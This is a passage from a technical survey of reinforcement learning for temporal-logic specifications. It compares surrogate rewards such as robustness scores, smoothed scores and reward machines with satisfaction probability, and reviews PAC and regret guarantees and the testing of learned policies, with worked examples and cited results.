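An agent that receives the score as its reward maximizes the average score, which can conflict with maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose one policy scores +10 or −1 with equal probability, and another always scores +1. The agent chooses the first because it averages 4.5 rather than 1, even though it satisfies the formula only half the time and the second always does.

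Large negative scores can also distort the choice of policy. A policy that satisfies the formula 90% of the time with a score of 1, and otherwise fails with a score of −10, averages −0.1. A policy that always misses the goal by 5 centimetres averages −0.05, so an agent that maximises the average score prefers it even though it never satisfies the formula.

In the two-route example with a deadline, the patient route needs a deadline of at least 161 steps to have the higher satisfaction probability. Scoring the routes also requires distances. If success scores 0.5 metres, the trap on the risky route is 0.1 metres outside the goal region, and the agent on the patient route waits 10 metres outside it, then the risky route averages 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. With a deadline of 161 steps, the patient route averages about −1.58, and it doesn't overtake the risky route until the deadline reaches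 445 steps. The distance to the waiting place doesn't affect the chance of success, but it nearly triples the deadline needed for the agent to make the right choice.

When every operator has a finite time window, the score depends on a fixed number of steps. In a finite environment it therefore passes Yang and colleagues' continuity test, and a learner can have a PAC guarantee for the average score. That guarantee doesn't cover the probability of satisfying the formula. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) doesn't maximize the average score and uses it only as an additional way to evaluate policies.

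### A reward after every step

After each step, Q-learning needs a reward that depends only on the current state, which a robustness score doesn't provide. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) solves this for the formulas "eventually φ" and "always φ", where judging φ takes only a few steps. It redefines the state as a window of the most recent states, long enough to compute φ's score.

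The number of windows grows quickly with their length. In one task, a robot patrolled a grid of 16 cells and had to visit two regions within every two-step interval. This needs windows of three states, and the grid allows 676 of them. If the robot had nine steps for each visit, the windows would contain ten states, and there would be about 480 million of them.

Other work tries to make the memory smaller. For a simple "always" or "eventually", the lowest or highest margin so far is enough, but nested formulas need more. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the run so far to compute an interval that must contain the final score. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) points out that intermediate scores alone don't remove the dependence on history. It uses ordinary LTL instead because the automaton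 provides a compact memory.

Even with windows, the score for "eventually" is a maximum over time, whereas Q-learning maximizes a sum. Aksaray and colleagues therefore use the *log-sum-exp* approximation

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^{βx₁} + … + e^{βxₙ}),

which is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β. They then drop the logarithm, since a larger sum always has a larger logarithm, and pay e^{βx} after each step, where x is the score of the current window. For "always", the reward is −e^{−βx}. To maximize the satisfaction probability instead, they replace x by 1 if the window satisfies φ and by 0 if not. Their theorem states that the resulting policy loses at most (log n)/β compared with the best one, where n is the number of windows in a run.

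The theorem doesn't hold in general when runs are random. Dropping the logarithm doesn't change how individual runs rank, but the policy with the highest average sum may not have the highest average logarithm. For example, with the formula "reach the goal within 7 steps" and β = 50, the theorem allows a loss of at most 0.042. Suppose one policy always visits the goal for exactly one step. Another has a 0.5 probability of reaching the goal on the first step and staying for seven steps, and otherwise never gets there. The second policy earns about 3.5 times as much on average, so the agent chooses it and satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 instead of 1. The sum rewards time spent at the goal, as does a fixed reward for every accepting visit. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) drops the logarithm in the same way in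 its derivation.

For "eventually", the exponential also encourages the agent to gamble. With β = 50, one step with a margin of 0.6 is worth 148 times as much as one step with a margin of 0.5, so a 1% chance of the first is worth more than a certainty of the second.

In experiments by Aksaray and colleagues, training on the score nevertheless worked better than maximizing satisfaction probability directly. After 2,000 training episodes on the patrol task, the policy trained on the score satisfied the formula in 93.6% of runs, compared with 73.2% for the other policy. The researchers attribute the difference to partial credit, which guides the search before the robot completes its first patrol.

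This grid couldn't reveal the problem of large positive scores, though. The two regions were single cells and the robot was always at the centre of a cell, so every successful run scored exactly 0.5. The learning rate also shrank by 5% per episode, which is too fast for the convergence theorem the paper cites to apply. After 200 episodes it was below 0.0001, so the comparison mostly shows which policy learned more in the early episodes.

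In the other test, the robot had seven steps to enter a region in the corner of a grid. Both policies succeeded in at least 99.9% of runs, but the average score was 1.497 for the policy trained on the score and 0.523 for the other. The higher-scoring policy took the robot on to the deepest cell, although the formula required it only to enter the region.

### Smoothing the score for gradients

If a program can differentiate the model of the robot, it can compute how a small change in each control would change the score, and adjust the controls accordingly. But as *GradSTL* (2025) notes, minimum and maximum are not differentiable everywhere. They have kinks where two values tie, and elsewhere the gradient passes through only one of the values. Log-sum-exp removes the kinks and spreads the gradient over all steps. For a minimum, the formula is

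min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^{−βx₁} + … + e^{−βxₙ}),

which lies below the true minimum by at most (log n)/β.

A smoothed score is *sound* if it is never positive on a run that violates the formula. The smoothed minimum is sound, but the smoothed maximum is not. Suppose a robot spends a five-step run waiting 0.1 metres outside the goal region. Its true score for "eventually at the goal" is −0.1. With β = 10, the smoothed score is −0.1 + (log 5)/10, or about +0.06. The error grows with the length of the run, so over 500 steps even a robot that waits 0.6 metres away gets a positive score.

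Subtracting (log n)/β from the smoothed maximum restores soundness, but it gives a negative score to some runs that satisfy the formula by a small margin. In nested formulas, the errors from each level add up. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) lists other smooth versions, including one based on arithmetic and geometric means.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second problem with log-sum-exp. Suppose a robot briefly cuts through a forbidden zone and then waits just outside it. Only the steps inside the zone need to change, but the waiting steps have almost the same margin, so each gets a share of the gradient. The longer the robot waits, the smaller the share left for the steps inside the zone.

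Their alternative, sparsemax, gives positive weight only to values close to the minimum or maximum. A parameter γ sets how close they must be. The error is at most γ/2, however long the run, and the smoothed score never exceeds the true one. On the five obstacle margins from the earlier example with γ = 0.2, all the weight goes to step 2 and the score is exactly 0.2. If all five margins were equal, they would share the weight and the score would be 0.08 too low.

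One test used a simulated vehicle that had to stay out of a red disk until it reached a green one. In the starting run, it cut 0.015 metres into the red disk and then waited beside it. The researchers measured each method's score for this run and the share of the gradient on the steps inside the disk. Starting from this run, an optimizer then reduced the control effort, a measure of how fast the vehicle drives and turns, under the condition that the smoothed score must not be negative:

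| Method | Score of the violating run | Gradient share, 3 s wait | Gradient share, 130 s wait | True score after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.015 | – | – | – |
| Log-sum-exp | +0.024 | 68% | 19% | −0.058 |
| Log-sum-exp, corrected | −0.076 | 68% | 19% | +0.045 |
| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 100% | 100% | +0.087 |

Plain log-sum-exp already gave the starting run a positive score, so nothing forced the optimizer to correct the violation, and its final run cut deeper into the disk. Plain log-sum-exp also gave +0.023 to a run of a simulated seven-joint arm next to a person, although the true score was −0.050. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violation fell from about 22% to 4% with log-sum-exp and stayed at 100% with sparsemax. On 40-second tasks, optimization with sparsemax typically needed one or two updates to find a run that satisfied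 the formula, compared with 17 to 20 for corrected log-sum-exp.

Sparsemax's larger error at ties makes it reject more runs that narrowly satisfy the formula. On the 40-second tasks, 3 of 32 optimizations never met its stricter condition. These tests used a known model and optimized single runs. Soundness guarantees that a run with a positive smoothed score satisfies the formula, but it does not determine how often a policy produces such runs in a random environment.

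### Linking the score to satisfaction probability

A positive average score gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. If no run can score above M, a policy with a positive average score J satisfies the formula with probability at least J/M, because only satisfying runs score above zero. With M = 10, the bound for the gambling policy is 0.45, close to the true value of 0.5. For the policy that always scores +1, the bound is only 0.1, although that policy always satisfies the formula.

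Capping all scores at 1 corrects that comparison, because the gambling policy then averages 0 and the reliable one averages 1. But the cap doesn't help when rare failures have very negative scores. Keeping only the sign of each score, +1 for success and −1 for failure, removes both distortions because the average then depends only on the satisfaction probability, though it also removes the partial credit.

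Using distances only for potential-based shaping is one way to keep both. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, the agent earns a fixed reward for completing the task, so its average reward is proportional to the satisfaction probability. The potential is the distance to the region that triggers the next automaton transition, plus an estimate of the distance from there to the end of the task. The shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is 0 at the end of every episode.

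*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses the score only for safety. The method uses the automaton to determine what must stay true at each stage of the task, and trains a network to predict whether the lowest future margin will be positive or negative. Among the actions that pass this check, the agent takes the one with the highest expected reward. Since only the sign matters, the margin's size and units have no effect. The paper suggests a threshold of 0 for passing, which is lenient in a random environment. If safe runs count as +1 and unsafe ones as −1, the average is above 0 whenever more than half the runs are safe. A 99% safety requirement would need a threshold of 0.98.

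In 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues built reward machines for STL that turn each margin into a probability that the predicate is true, as if the measurement were noisy. In their example, this probability is 0.5 at the edge of the target region, 0.6 at a distance of 0.1 inside it, and 1 at distances of 0.5 or more, so going deeper than 0.5 does not raise it further. The machine stores a timer for each deadline that is still running instead of a window of past states. Rewards follow the 2019 two-discount scheme for Büchi automata.

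A policy with an expected return of exactly 1 is guaranteed to satisfy the formula with probability 1. This guarantee covers few cases, because every step outside the accepting states lowers the return. If a task takes time to complete, its return can approach 1 but never reach it. Returns below 1 are not satisfaction probabilities. When a formula joins two requirements with "and", the machine gives half the weight to each. A policy that always meets one and never the other can therefore earn about 0.5, more than a policy that meets both with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither.

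Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks in which a signal had to rise above 3 and then fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to the range between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit. They report that, over five training runs per method, their agents learned faster and satisfied long specifications more often than agents rewarded with robustness scores. Their agents also had higher robustness scores, although they weren't trained to maximize them.

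## Keeping the formula and assuming more about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the LTL formula can instead drop the impossibility theorem's assumption that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for all of LTL if the designer can guarantee a known positive lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

### A lower bound on the transition probabilities

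The simplest promise is a lower bound on p_min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment. Suppose the learner knows that p_min is at least 0.01 and keeps failing on the patient route. If the route works at all, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.01, so n failures in a row have probability at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 at n = 299. After 299 failures the learner can treat the route as a dead end, and it will wrongly reject a working route at most 5% of the time. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, give the general rule

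n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1−p_min).

For p_min = 0.001 the same confidence takes 2,995 attempts, and for one in a million it takes about 3 million.

A learner has to make many such judgements, and any of them could be wrong, so Ashok and colleagues divide the allowed error among all the transitions that might exist. An action can have at most 1/p_min possible next states, because their probabilities add to 1. The two-route example has five state-action pairs, so with p_min = 0.01 there are at most 500 transitions, and each gets an error allowance of 0.05/500 = 0.0001. The learner then needs 917 failures instead of 299 to declare a dead end.

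A learner that knows which transitions are possible must still estimate their probabilities. Suppose a waiting agent reaches the goal with probability 0.009 per step and a trap with probability 0.001, and so ends at the goal with probability 0.9. If the learner estimates 0.008 and 0.002, it computes 0.8 instead. Estimation errors therefore have to be small compared with the probabilities of the rarest transitions that matter.

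Perez and colleagues prove that estimating each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T) keeps the error in any memoryless policy's satisfaction probability below 3ε, where T is a measure of time explained below. The result requires that the learned model contain no impossible transitions. This excludes the earlier fire example, where a model error of 0.001 turned a permanent self-loop into one that the agent eventually leaves. A learner that estimates probabilities by counting meets this requirement because it never observes an impossible transition. It may still miss a possible one, but the bound on p_min limits that risk.

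### Assumptions about time

Other PAC algorithms assume a limit on how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gave an early algorithm of this kind. The number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the sizes of the environment and the automaton, 1/ε, 1/δ and a finite time horizon. Ashok and colleagues identify this horizon with the *mixing time*, which is roughly the number of steps a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. They add that the algorithm has to restart from states other than the start state. According to Perez and colleagues, it also has to know which transitions are possible.

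Perez and colleagues replace the mixing time with the *ε-recurrence time*. Under a fixed policy, every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and keeps revisiting all of them. The policy's recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, a run of T steps visits every state in some such set twice. The MDP's recurrence time is the largest of these values over all memoryless policies. On the patient route, this set contains only the goal. The agent arrives within 299 steps with probability 95% and needs one more step for the second visit, so T is 300 for ε = 0.05.

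Their algorithm, ω-PAC, explores by being optimistic. It treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times as if it led to certain success, computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps. The policy therefore seeks out unfamiliar actions whenever they might be worth taking. Once the agent has tried all the actions in every state that the policy can reach within T steps at least k times, the algorithm returns the policy. With probability at least 1−δ it is within 6ε of optimal if

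k ≥ ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T² / (2ε²).

Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid where a robot had to keep returning to two cells without entering a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.3. Training took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. They conclude that k may be larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough.

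Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced a third measure in 2024, the *expected conditional distance*. It is the average number of steps to the goal, counting only runs that reach it. Including runs that fall into the trap would make the average infinite, because they never arrive. The conditional distance is 1 on the risky route and 100 on the patient route.

Suppose the learner knows that some optimal policy has a conditional distance of at most L. Then at most a fraction L/H of that policy's successful runs can take longer than H steps, since otherwise their average would exceed L. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), which extends the idea to games between two players, therefore uses the horizon

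H = 2(L+1)/ε.

Cutting runs off after H steps lowers the optimal policy's value by at most ε/2, and an algorithm for H-step problems can use the other ε/2 as its tolerance. With L = 100 and ε = 0.05, H is 4,040. The learner still has a deadline, but it now also has a guarantee for the original formula.

| What the learner must know | Two-route example, ε = 0.05 | Growth in the number of samples |
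|---|---|---|
| Time to steady state | about 300 steps | polynomial in that time |
| ε-recurrence time T | 300 steps | \|S\|³\|A\|T³/ε⁴, apart from logarithms |
| Expected conditional distance L | 100 steps | that of an H-step algorithm, with H = 2(L+1)/ε |

### What a user could know

A bound on p_min is realistic when someone has written down the probabilities. Ashok and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, whose rates often have known bounds. They add that a program can read the bound from a model written in the PRISM model checker's language without building the state space. If a robot trains in a simulator, the simulator's programmers may know the smallest probability in the code. For a physical robot, nobody may know how rarely a wheel slips or a sensor fails. The bound must also cover every transition, so a single fault with a probability of one in a million keeps p_min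 at or below that value for the whole environment.

A bound that is too low only makes the learner collect more samples than it needs, but one that is too high makes the guarantee false, and the error may not be visible in the data. Suppose the user specifies p_min ≥ 0.01 but the patient route succeeds with probability 0.001 per step. The chance that 299 attempts all fail is then 74%, so the learner will probably reject the best route at a stated confidence of 95%.

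The mixing time is harder to supply. Ashok and colleagues note that computing it is at least as hard as the original problem. The recurrence time T is similarly hard to supply because it covers every memoryless policy, including bad ones. An engineer may know that a robot with a good policy settles into its patrol within 20 steps, but T must also cover a policy that pushes the robot against a wall until it happens to slip past.

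A user who knows p_min can calculate a limit on T, since Perez and colleagues prove that

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1−p_min^|S|).

However, the limit can be far too large. For the 12-state product with a smallest probability of 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

Expected conditional distance seems the easiest of the time measures to judge from experience, because it concerns only one good policy. A warehouse manager may know that successful deliveries take two minutes on average. But the policy has to be optimal for the formula, and the familiar way of doing a task may not be optimal. If the manager has seen only the risky route, L = 1 will seem right. This gives H = 80. The patient route succeeds within 80 steps with probability 0.55, so the learner chooses the risky route, which scores 0.8.

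### Best-effort intervals

Algorithms with a PAC guarantee fix a tolerance and collect enough samples to meet it. Under the p_min assumption, this can take impossibly long. Ashok and colleagues calculate that for a benchmark with 272 states, an earlier algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues would take about 10³³⁸ steps before its first update. Their own algorithm runs for as long as the user likes, then returns an interval that contains the best achievable probability with probability at least 1−δ. The width of the interval, ε′, is the precision achieved. In the worst case, ε′ is 1 and the interval runs from 0 to 1, which gives no information about the probability.

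The algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state and subtracts a margin

c = √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n)

from the observed frequency, where n is the number of samples and δ′ the error allowance for one transition. Because it subtracts a margin from every frequency, some probability is left unassigned. For the lower end of the interval, the algorithm counts all of this as failure, and for the upper end it counts all of it as success.

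Suppose an action leads to the goal or to a trap with equal probability, and in five samples the agent reaches the goal once and the trap four times. With δ′ = 0.1 the margin is 0.48. The lower confidence bound on the probability of the trap is then 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the interval for the probability of reaching the goal is [0, 0.68]. After 500 samples the margin is below 0.05 and the interval is about 0.1 wide.

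If the agent has only ever seen a waiting state lead back to itself, that state's upper value depends only on itself and stays at 1. The algorithm therefore applies the rule for dead ends to loops, setting a loop's upper value to 0 once the agent has tried the actions in it often enough without leaving. This step requires p_min. Without it, the lower value would still be valid, but the upper value could never fall below 1, because any apparent trap might have a very rare exit.

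The user can look at the interval at any time. The algorithm alternates between collecting data and recalculating the interval, and allows an error probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. Ashok and colleagues also prove that some schedule of simulations would reach any chosen ε, but the schedule is too long to be practical, and they describe the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

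The algorithm gives much better intervals if the learner also knows how many next states each action has. The patient route shows why. Suppose the observed frequency of success is exactly 0.01, with δ′ = 0.0001 as before. Without the extra knowledge, the lower end counts the unassigned probability as failure at every step, which gives

(0.01 − c) / (0.01 + c).

The lower end takes about 70 million samples to reach 0.95. But if the learner is told that waiting leads only to the goal or to more waiting, then in the worst case the unassigned probability keeps the agent waiting, and it can try again. The lower end then rises to 1 once c falls below 0.01, which takes about 46,000 samples.

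Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for 30 minutes on 16 benchmarks, 11 of them MDPs and five of them games:

| Precision after 30 minutes | p_min only | p_min and number of next states |
|---|---|---|
| ε′ below 0.01 | 2 benchmarks | 15 benchmarks |
| ε′ from 0.01 to 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| ε′ above 0.1 but below 1 | 5 | 0 |
| ε′ = 1 | 5 | 0 |

With p_min alone, the algorithm gave no information on almost a third of the benchmarks. The user can at least see this from the width, whereas a learned policy alone would not show it. Size was not the only factor. The algorithm reached a precision of 0.026 on a benchmark with 27,766 states after exploring only 4% of them, but the precision stayed at 1 on a benchmark with 956 states.

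### Guessing the missing number in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues don't ask the user for p_min. As described earlier, their algorithm guesses it as 1/2ᵏ at stage k, with the same value for ε and δ. The argument that only optimal policies appear after some finite stage has three steps, which the two-route example can illustrate:

1. The guess eventually drops below the true p_min. For p_min = 0.01 this happens at stage 7, where the guess is 1/128. From then on, with enough simulations in each stage, the stage's policy is within 1/2ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
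2. The algorithm considers only deterministic memoryless policies, and a finite environment has finitely many. There is therefore a smallest gap between the best policies and the next best. In the example the gap is 0.2. Once the tolerance is smaller than the gap, a near-optimal policy has to be exactly optimal. This is already true from stage 3.
3. From stage 7 onwards, the probabilities of a wrong policy are at most 1/128, 1/256, 1/512 and so on, which add up to 1/64. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, when the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, only finitely many of the events happen, with probability 1. So there is a last stage with a wrong policy.

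If the failure probability were 1/k instead of 1/2ᵏ, the sum would be infinite and the third step would fail. Le and colleagues' translation to average rewards guarantees only that the policies' values approach the optimum.

The learner can't determine which stage is the last wrong one. Suppose the patient route succeeds with probability 0.001 per step. At stage 5 the algorithm assumes p_min = 1/32, and even without dividing up the error allowance, it needs only 110 failures in a row to classify the route as a dead end. There is a 90% chance that 110 attempts all fail, and if they do, the data look the same as if the route really were a dead end and the risky route were optimal. At stage 10 the algorithm requires 7,095 failures in a row, which has a probability below 0.1%. A user who has seen the same policy at stages 3, 4 and 5 therefore can't know whether it has converged or will change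 at stage 10.

Knowing more about the environment would give a limit on the stage, though a very loose one. If all the probabilities are fractions, let D be the largest common denominator needed for any single action. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that two different policy values differ by at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

In the two-route example, D is 100 and the formula gives about 10⁻³⁹. The tolerance falls to that level at stage 131, although stage 3 would be enough for the true gap of 0.2.

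The proof also requires too many simulations to run in practice. Palasamudram and colleagues allow for the case where the agent can observe the rarest transition only by choosing the right random action in every state along the way. For an environment with four states and two actions, at stage 7 with random exploration half the time, their bound on this probability is (1/512)⁴. At that probability, observing the transition once would take about 70 billion simulations on average, and the proof requires many observations. They call the theoretical number astronomically large and instead use one that grows with k² and the number of discovered states.

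Their program also stops a run that has discovered no new state for |S|² steps, and ends training when more data no longer narrows the interval by more than a set amount. They had to add a minimum number of stages because in some experiments the interval didn't start to improve until late. The proof doesn't cover these changes, so the experiments test a heuristic version of the algorithm.

They tested this version on nine benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The median stage at which the policy settled was 2, and the mean was 2.3. Some of the results were:

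| Benchmark | States | Best achievable probability | Probability under learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Dining Philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

The stage number is a poor measure of the amount of work, since CSMA needed over half a billion samples to settle at stage 2. Zeroconf doesn't test learning, because its best achievable probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal. The other results suggest that good policies often appear long before the theory can guarantee them. Dining Philosophers is also the 956-state benchmark on which the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, even when given p_min, still had an interval of width 1 after 30 minutes. However, the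 researchers could recognise success only because they already knew the best achievable probability.

Palasamudram and colleagues suggest that a learner could guess the mixing time or the expected conditional distance in the same way.

### Regret during learning

A learner that works while it trains also needs its earlier policies to be good. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure this by *regret*. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

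R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K).

An algorithm is *regret-free* if R(K)/K, the average loss per episode, tends to 0. With high probability, the proposed algorithm's regret grows roughly as √K. The algorithm requires a known lower bound on p_min.

For a goal such as "reach the exit without entering a bad state", the algorithm starts each episode with a set of models that fit the data so far. It picks the model that makes success most likely and follows the best policy for that model. If the agent enters a bad state, it returns to the start and the episode continues. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

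The algorithm sets a new deadline for each episode so that, if the optimistic model were right, the chance of missing it would shrink as k grows. Majumdar and colleagues show that the number of episodes that miss their deadline grows more slowly than K, and each of these adds at most 1 to the regret. For the remaining episodes, they bound the loss by how far the optimistic model can still be from the truth.

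For other LTL formulas, the learner first uses p_min to find out which transitions are possible. This is enough to turn the task into a reachability goal on the product. Unlike an earlier PAC method by Voloshin and colleagues, the algorithm doesn't need a generative model. Majumdar and colleagues report that it converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues in a grid test.

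The bound is loose. In the two-route example with δ = 0.05, deadlines of about 1,300 steps would be long enough for the patient route, but the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.05 only after roughly 400 billion episodes.

The two groups disagree about whose guarantee is better. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a guarantee in the limit gives no insight into performance during learning, whereas a regret bound limits the loss after any finite number of episodes. They say in their abstract that earlier algorithms for LTL had only guarantees in the limit, which overlooks the PAC algorithms they discuss in the paper. Palasamudram and colleagues, writing later, call regret-free guarantees "significantly weaker" because they allow infinitely many non-optimal policies.

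Palasamudram and colleagues are right about the definitions. An algorithm that used a worthless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all others, would be regret-free but would never stop making mistakes. Conversely, if a sequence of policies is optimal from some point on, its total loss stops growing, so its average loss tends to 0.

But the result of Majumdar and colleagues includes a rate, which the definition of "regret-free" leaves out. The staged algorithm has no such rate, because its user doesn't know when the guesses become correct. Its guarantee also covers only the policy it outputs at the end of each stage. While it collects data, it keeps choosing random actions with a fixed probability, so the robot's behaviour during training may never become optimal.

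Much of the difference comes from the assumption about p_min. If the staged learner were given a lower bound of 0.01 on p_min, it could verify that its guesses were low enough from stage 7 onwards, and with the full number of simulations each later policy would have a PAC guarantee. A regret bound doesn't identify a good policy. An average loss of 0.01 over 10,000 episodes allows for 100 policies that never satisfy the formula, and the last policy could be one of them. A user who wants to deploy a single policy could pick one of the 10,000 at random, which gives an expected loss of 0.01.

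## Testing learned policies against the original formula

The score measured during training is the value of the surrogate objective, which can be far from the satisfaction probability. In the two-route example with γ = 0.99, a learned policy that takes the patient route has a discounted score of about 0.50, although it satisfies F goal with probability 1.

The error can also make a policy look better than it is. When the objective that discounts only accepting visits is rescaled so that the best score is 1, it equals Hahn and colleagues' probability of reaching the winning sink. That probability is never below the satisfaction probability and can be well above it, although Bagatella and colleagues describe the objective as a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. A user who wants to know how well a policy satisfies the formula has to measure that separately.

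### Model checking a learned policy

If a model of the environment is available, a model checker can compute the satisfaction probability without running the policy. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the environment and the automaton together form a Markov chain, which is an MDP with only one action in each state. The calculation has two steps:

1. The model checker finds the sets of states in which runs eventually settle and marks those that contain an accepting state.
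2. It computes the probability of reaching a marked set by solving one linear equation per state.

On the patient route, the only such set is the goal. The probability x of reaching it from the waiting state satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.99x, so x = 1. The length of the wait doesn't matter, because the equation covers runs of every length.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, used this method to track learning. Their agents learned by Q-learning, without access to the transition probabilities. After every 10,000 training steps, the PRISM model checker computed the probability that the current policy would satisfy the formula in the true environment. Their learning curves therefore show the probability the user cares about, averaged over 100 training runs.

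This method needs the true transition probabilities and a state space small enough to analyse. Researchers have both for a benchmark, but a user who had both could compute the best policy directly instead of learning it. A model estimated from data is a risky substitute. In the earlier fire example, an error of 0.001 changed the computed probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0.

### What rollouts can settle

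Without a model, the user can run the finished policy many times and count successes. Each run, or *rollout*, stops after some number of steps, so it can settle F goal only by reaching the goal, and G safe only by becoming unsafe. On average, the success rate is therefore too low for F goal and too high for G safe, as with a fixed deadline.

The cut-off can also reverse the ranking of two policies. If unfinished rollouts count as failures, the risky route has a higher expected success rate than the patient one in rollouts shorter than 161 steps.

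If a policy completes 300 rollouts of 1,000 steps each without a failure, the user can be 95% confident, by the calculation used earlier for dead ends, that it fails in less than about 1% of such rollouts.

The test gives no information about step 1,001, so a robot whose battery lasts exactly 1,000 steps would pass every time and then stop. If the user also assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step, the 300,000 safe steps limit that chance to about 1 in 100,000. That may still be too high, because a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means a 94% chance of an accident over the warehouse robot's eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps.

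The calculation also assumes that the user tests one policy, chosen in advance. A policy that fails in 1% of rollouts passes the 300-rollout test about 5% of the time. If a user tests 20 such policies, saved at different points in training, at least one will pass 63% of the time. A policy selected this way needs to be tested again on new rollouts.

### What recent systems achieve

Recent deep-learning systems work in environments that are hard to model-check, such as simulated robots with continuous positions, so their developers test policies with rollouts instead. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) and SemLTL, introduced in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), each train a single policy that can follow new formulas without further training. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), by Manganaris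 and colleagues, trains a separate policy for each formula.

| System | What it trains on | Test for tasks that end | Test for tasks that repeat forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | discounted reward for completing a sequence of subgoals | share of episodes that complete the task | average accepting visits per episode |
| SemLTL | discounted reward of 1 per accepting visit | share of episodes that complete the task | average accepting visits per episode |
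| ACQL | discounted reward for being at the final goal, with a safety constraint | share of rollouts that satisfy the formula for all 1,000 steps | share of rollouts with at least one full loop and no unsafe step |

DeepLTL trains an agent on random sequences of subgoals, each with labels to reach and labels to avoid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for reaching a label it should avoid. When a user supplies a formula, the program builds its LDBA and lists the paths that visit accepting states infinitely often. It turns each path into a sequence of subgoals, and the agent follows the sequence with the highest predicted value.

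Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 finite tasks in a letter grid and two continuous worlds. They trained five policies in each world and ran each policy for 500 episodes per task. DeepLTL completed 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. On every task, it matched or beat two baselines, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. LTL2Action feeds the formula itself to a neural network, while GCRL-LTL learns to reach one proposition at a time and plans a route through the automaton. The baselines' lowest success rates were 7% and 0%, respectively.

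Listing all the paths takes too long for large automata. SemLTL avoids this by building only the automaton states it visits. It labels each state with the formulas that remain to be satisfied and computes the policy's inputs from those formulas. In one group of tasks on the letter grid, the agent had to complete one of six sequences of four letters while always avoiding another letter. The automata had 1,072 states on average, of which SemLTL built about seven. SemLTL completed 91% of episodes and LTL2Action 12%, while DeepLTL did not produce an action within ten minutes. On tasks that DeepLTL could handle, it and SemLTL had similar success rates. DeepLTL's was sometimes higher, as in one group of robot navigation tasks where it completed 98% of episodes and SemLTL 93%.

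Manganaris and colleagues tested ACQL, which keeps reward and safety separate, on five tasks with each of three simulated robots: a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker. For each combination they trained five policies and ran each one 16 times. ACQL's average success rates ranged from 60% to 100%. On the nine combinations with a region to avoid, neither baseline exceeded 15%. One baseline ended training episodes after a violation, and the other gave a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step.

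The averages can hide large differences between policies. For example, the 60% result has a standard deviation of 54.8 points across the five policies, which is possible only if three policies always succeeded on this test and two never did.

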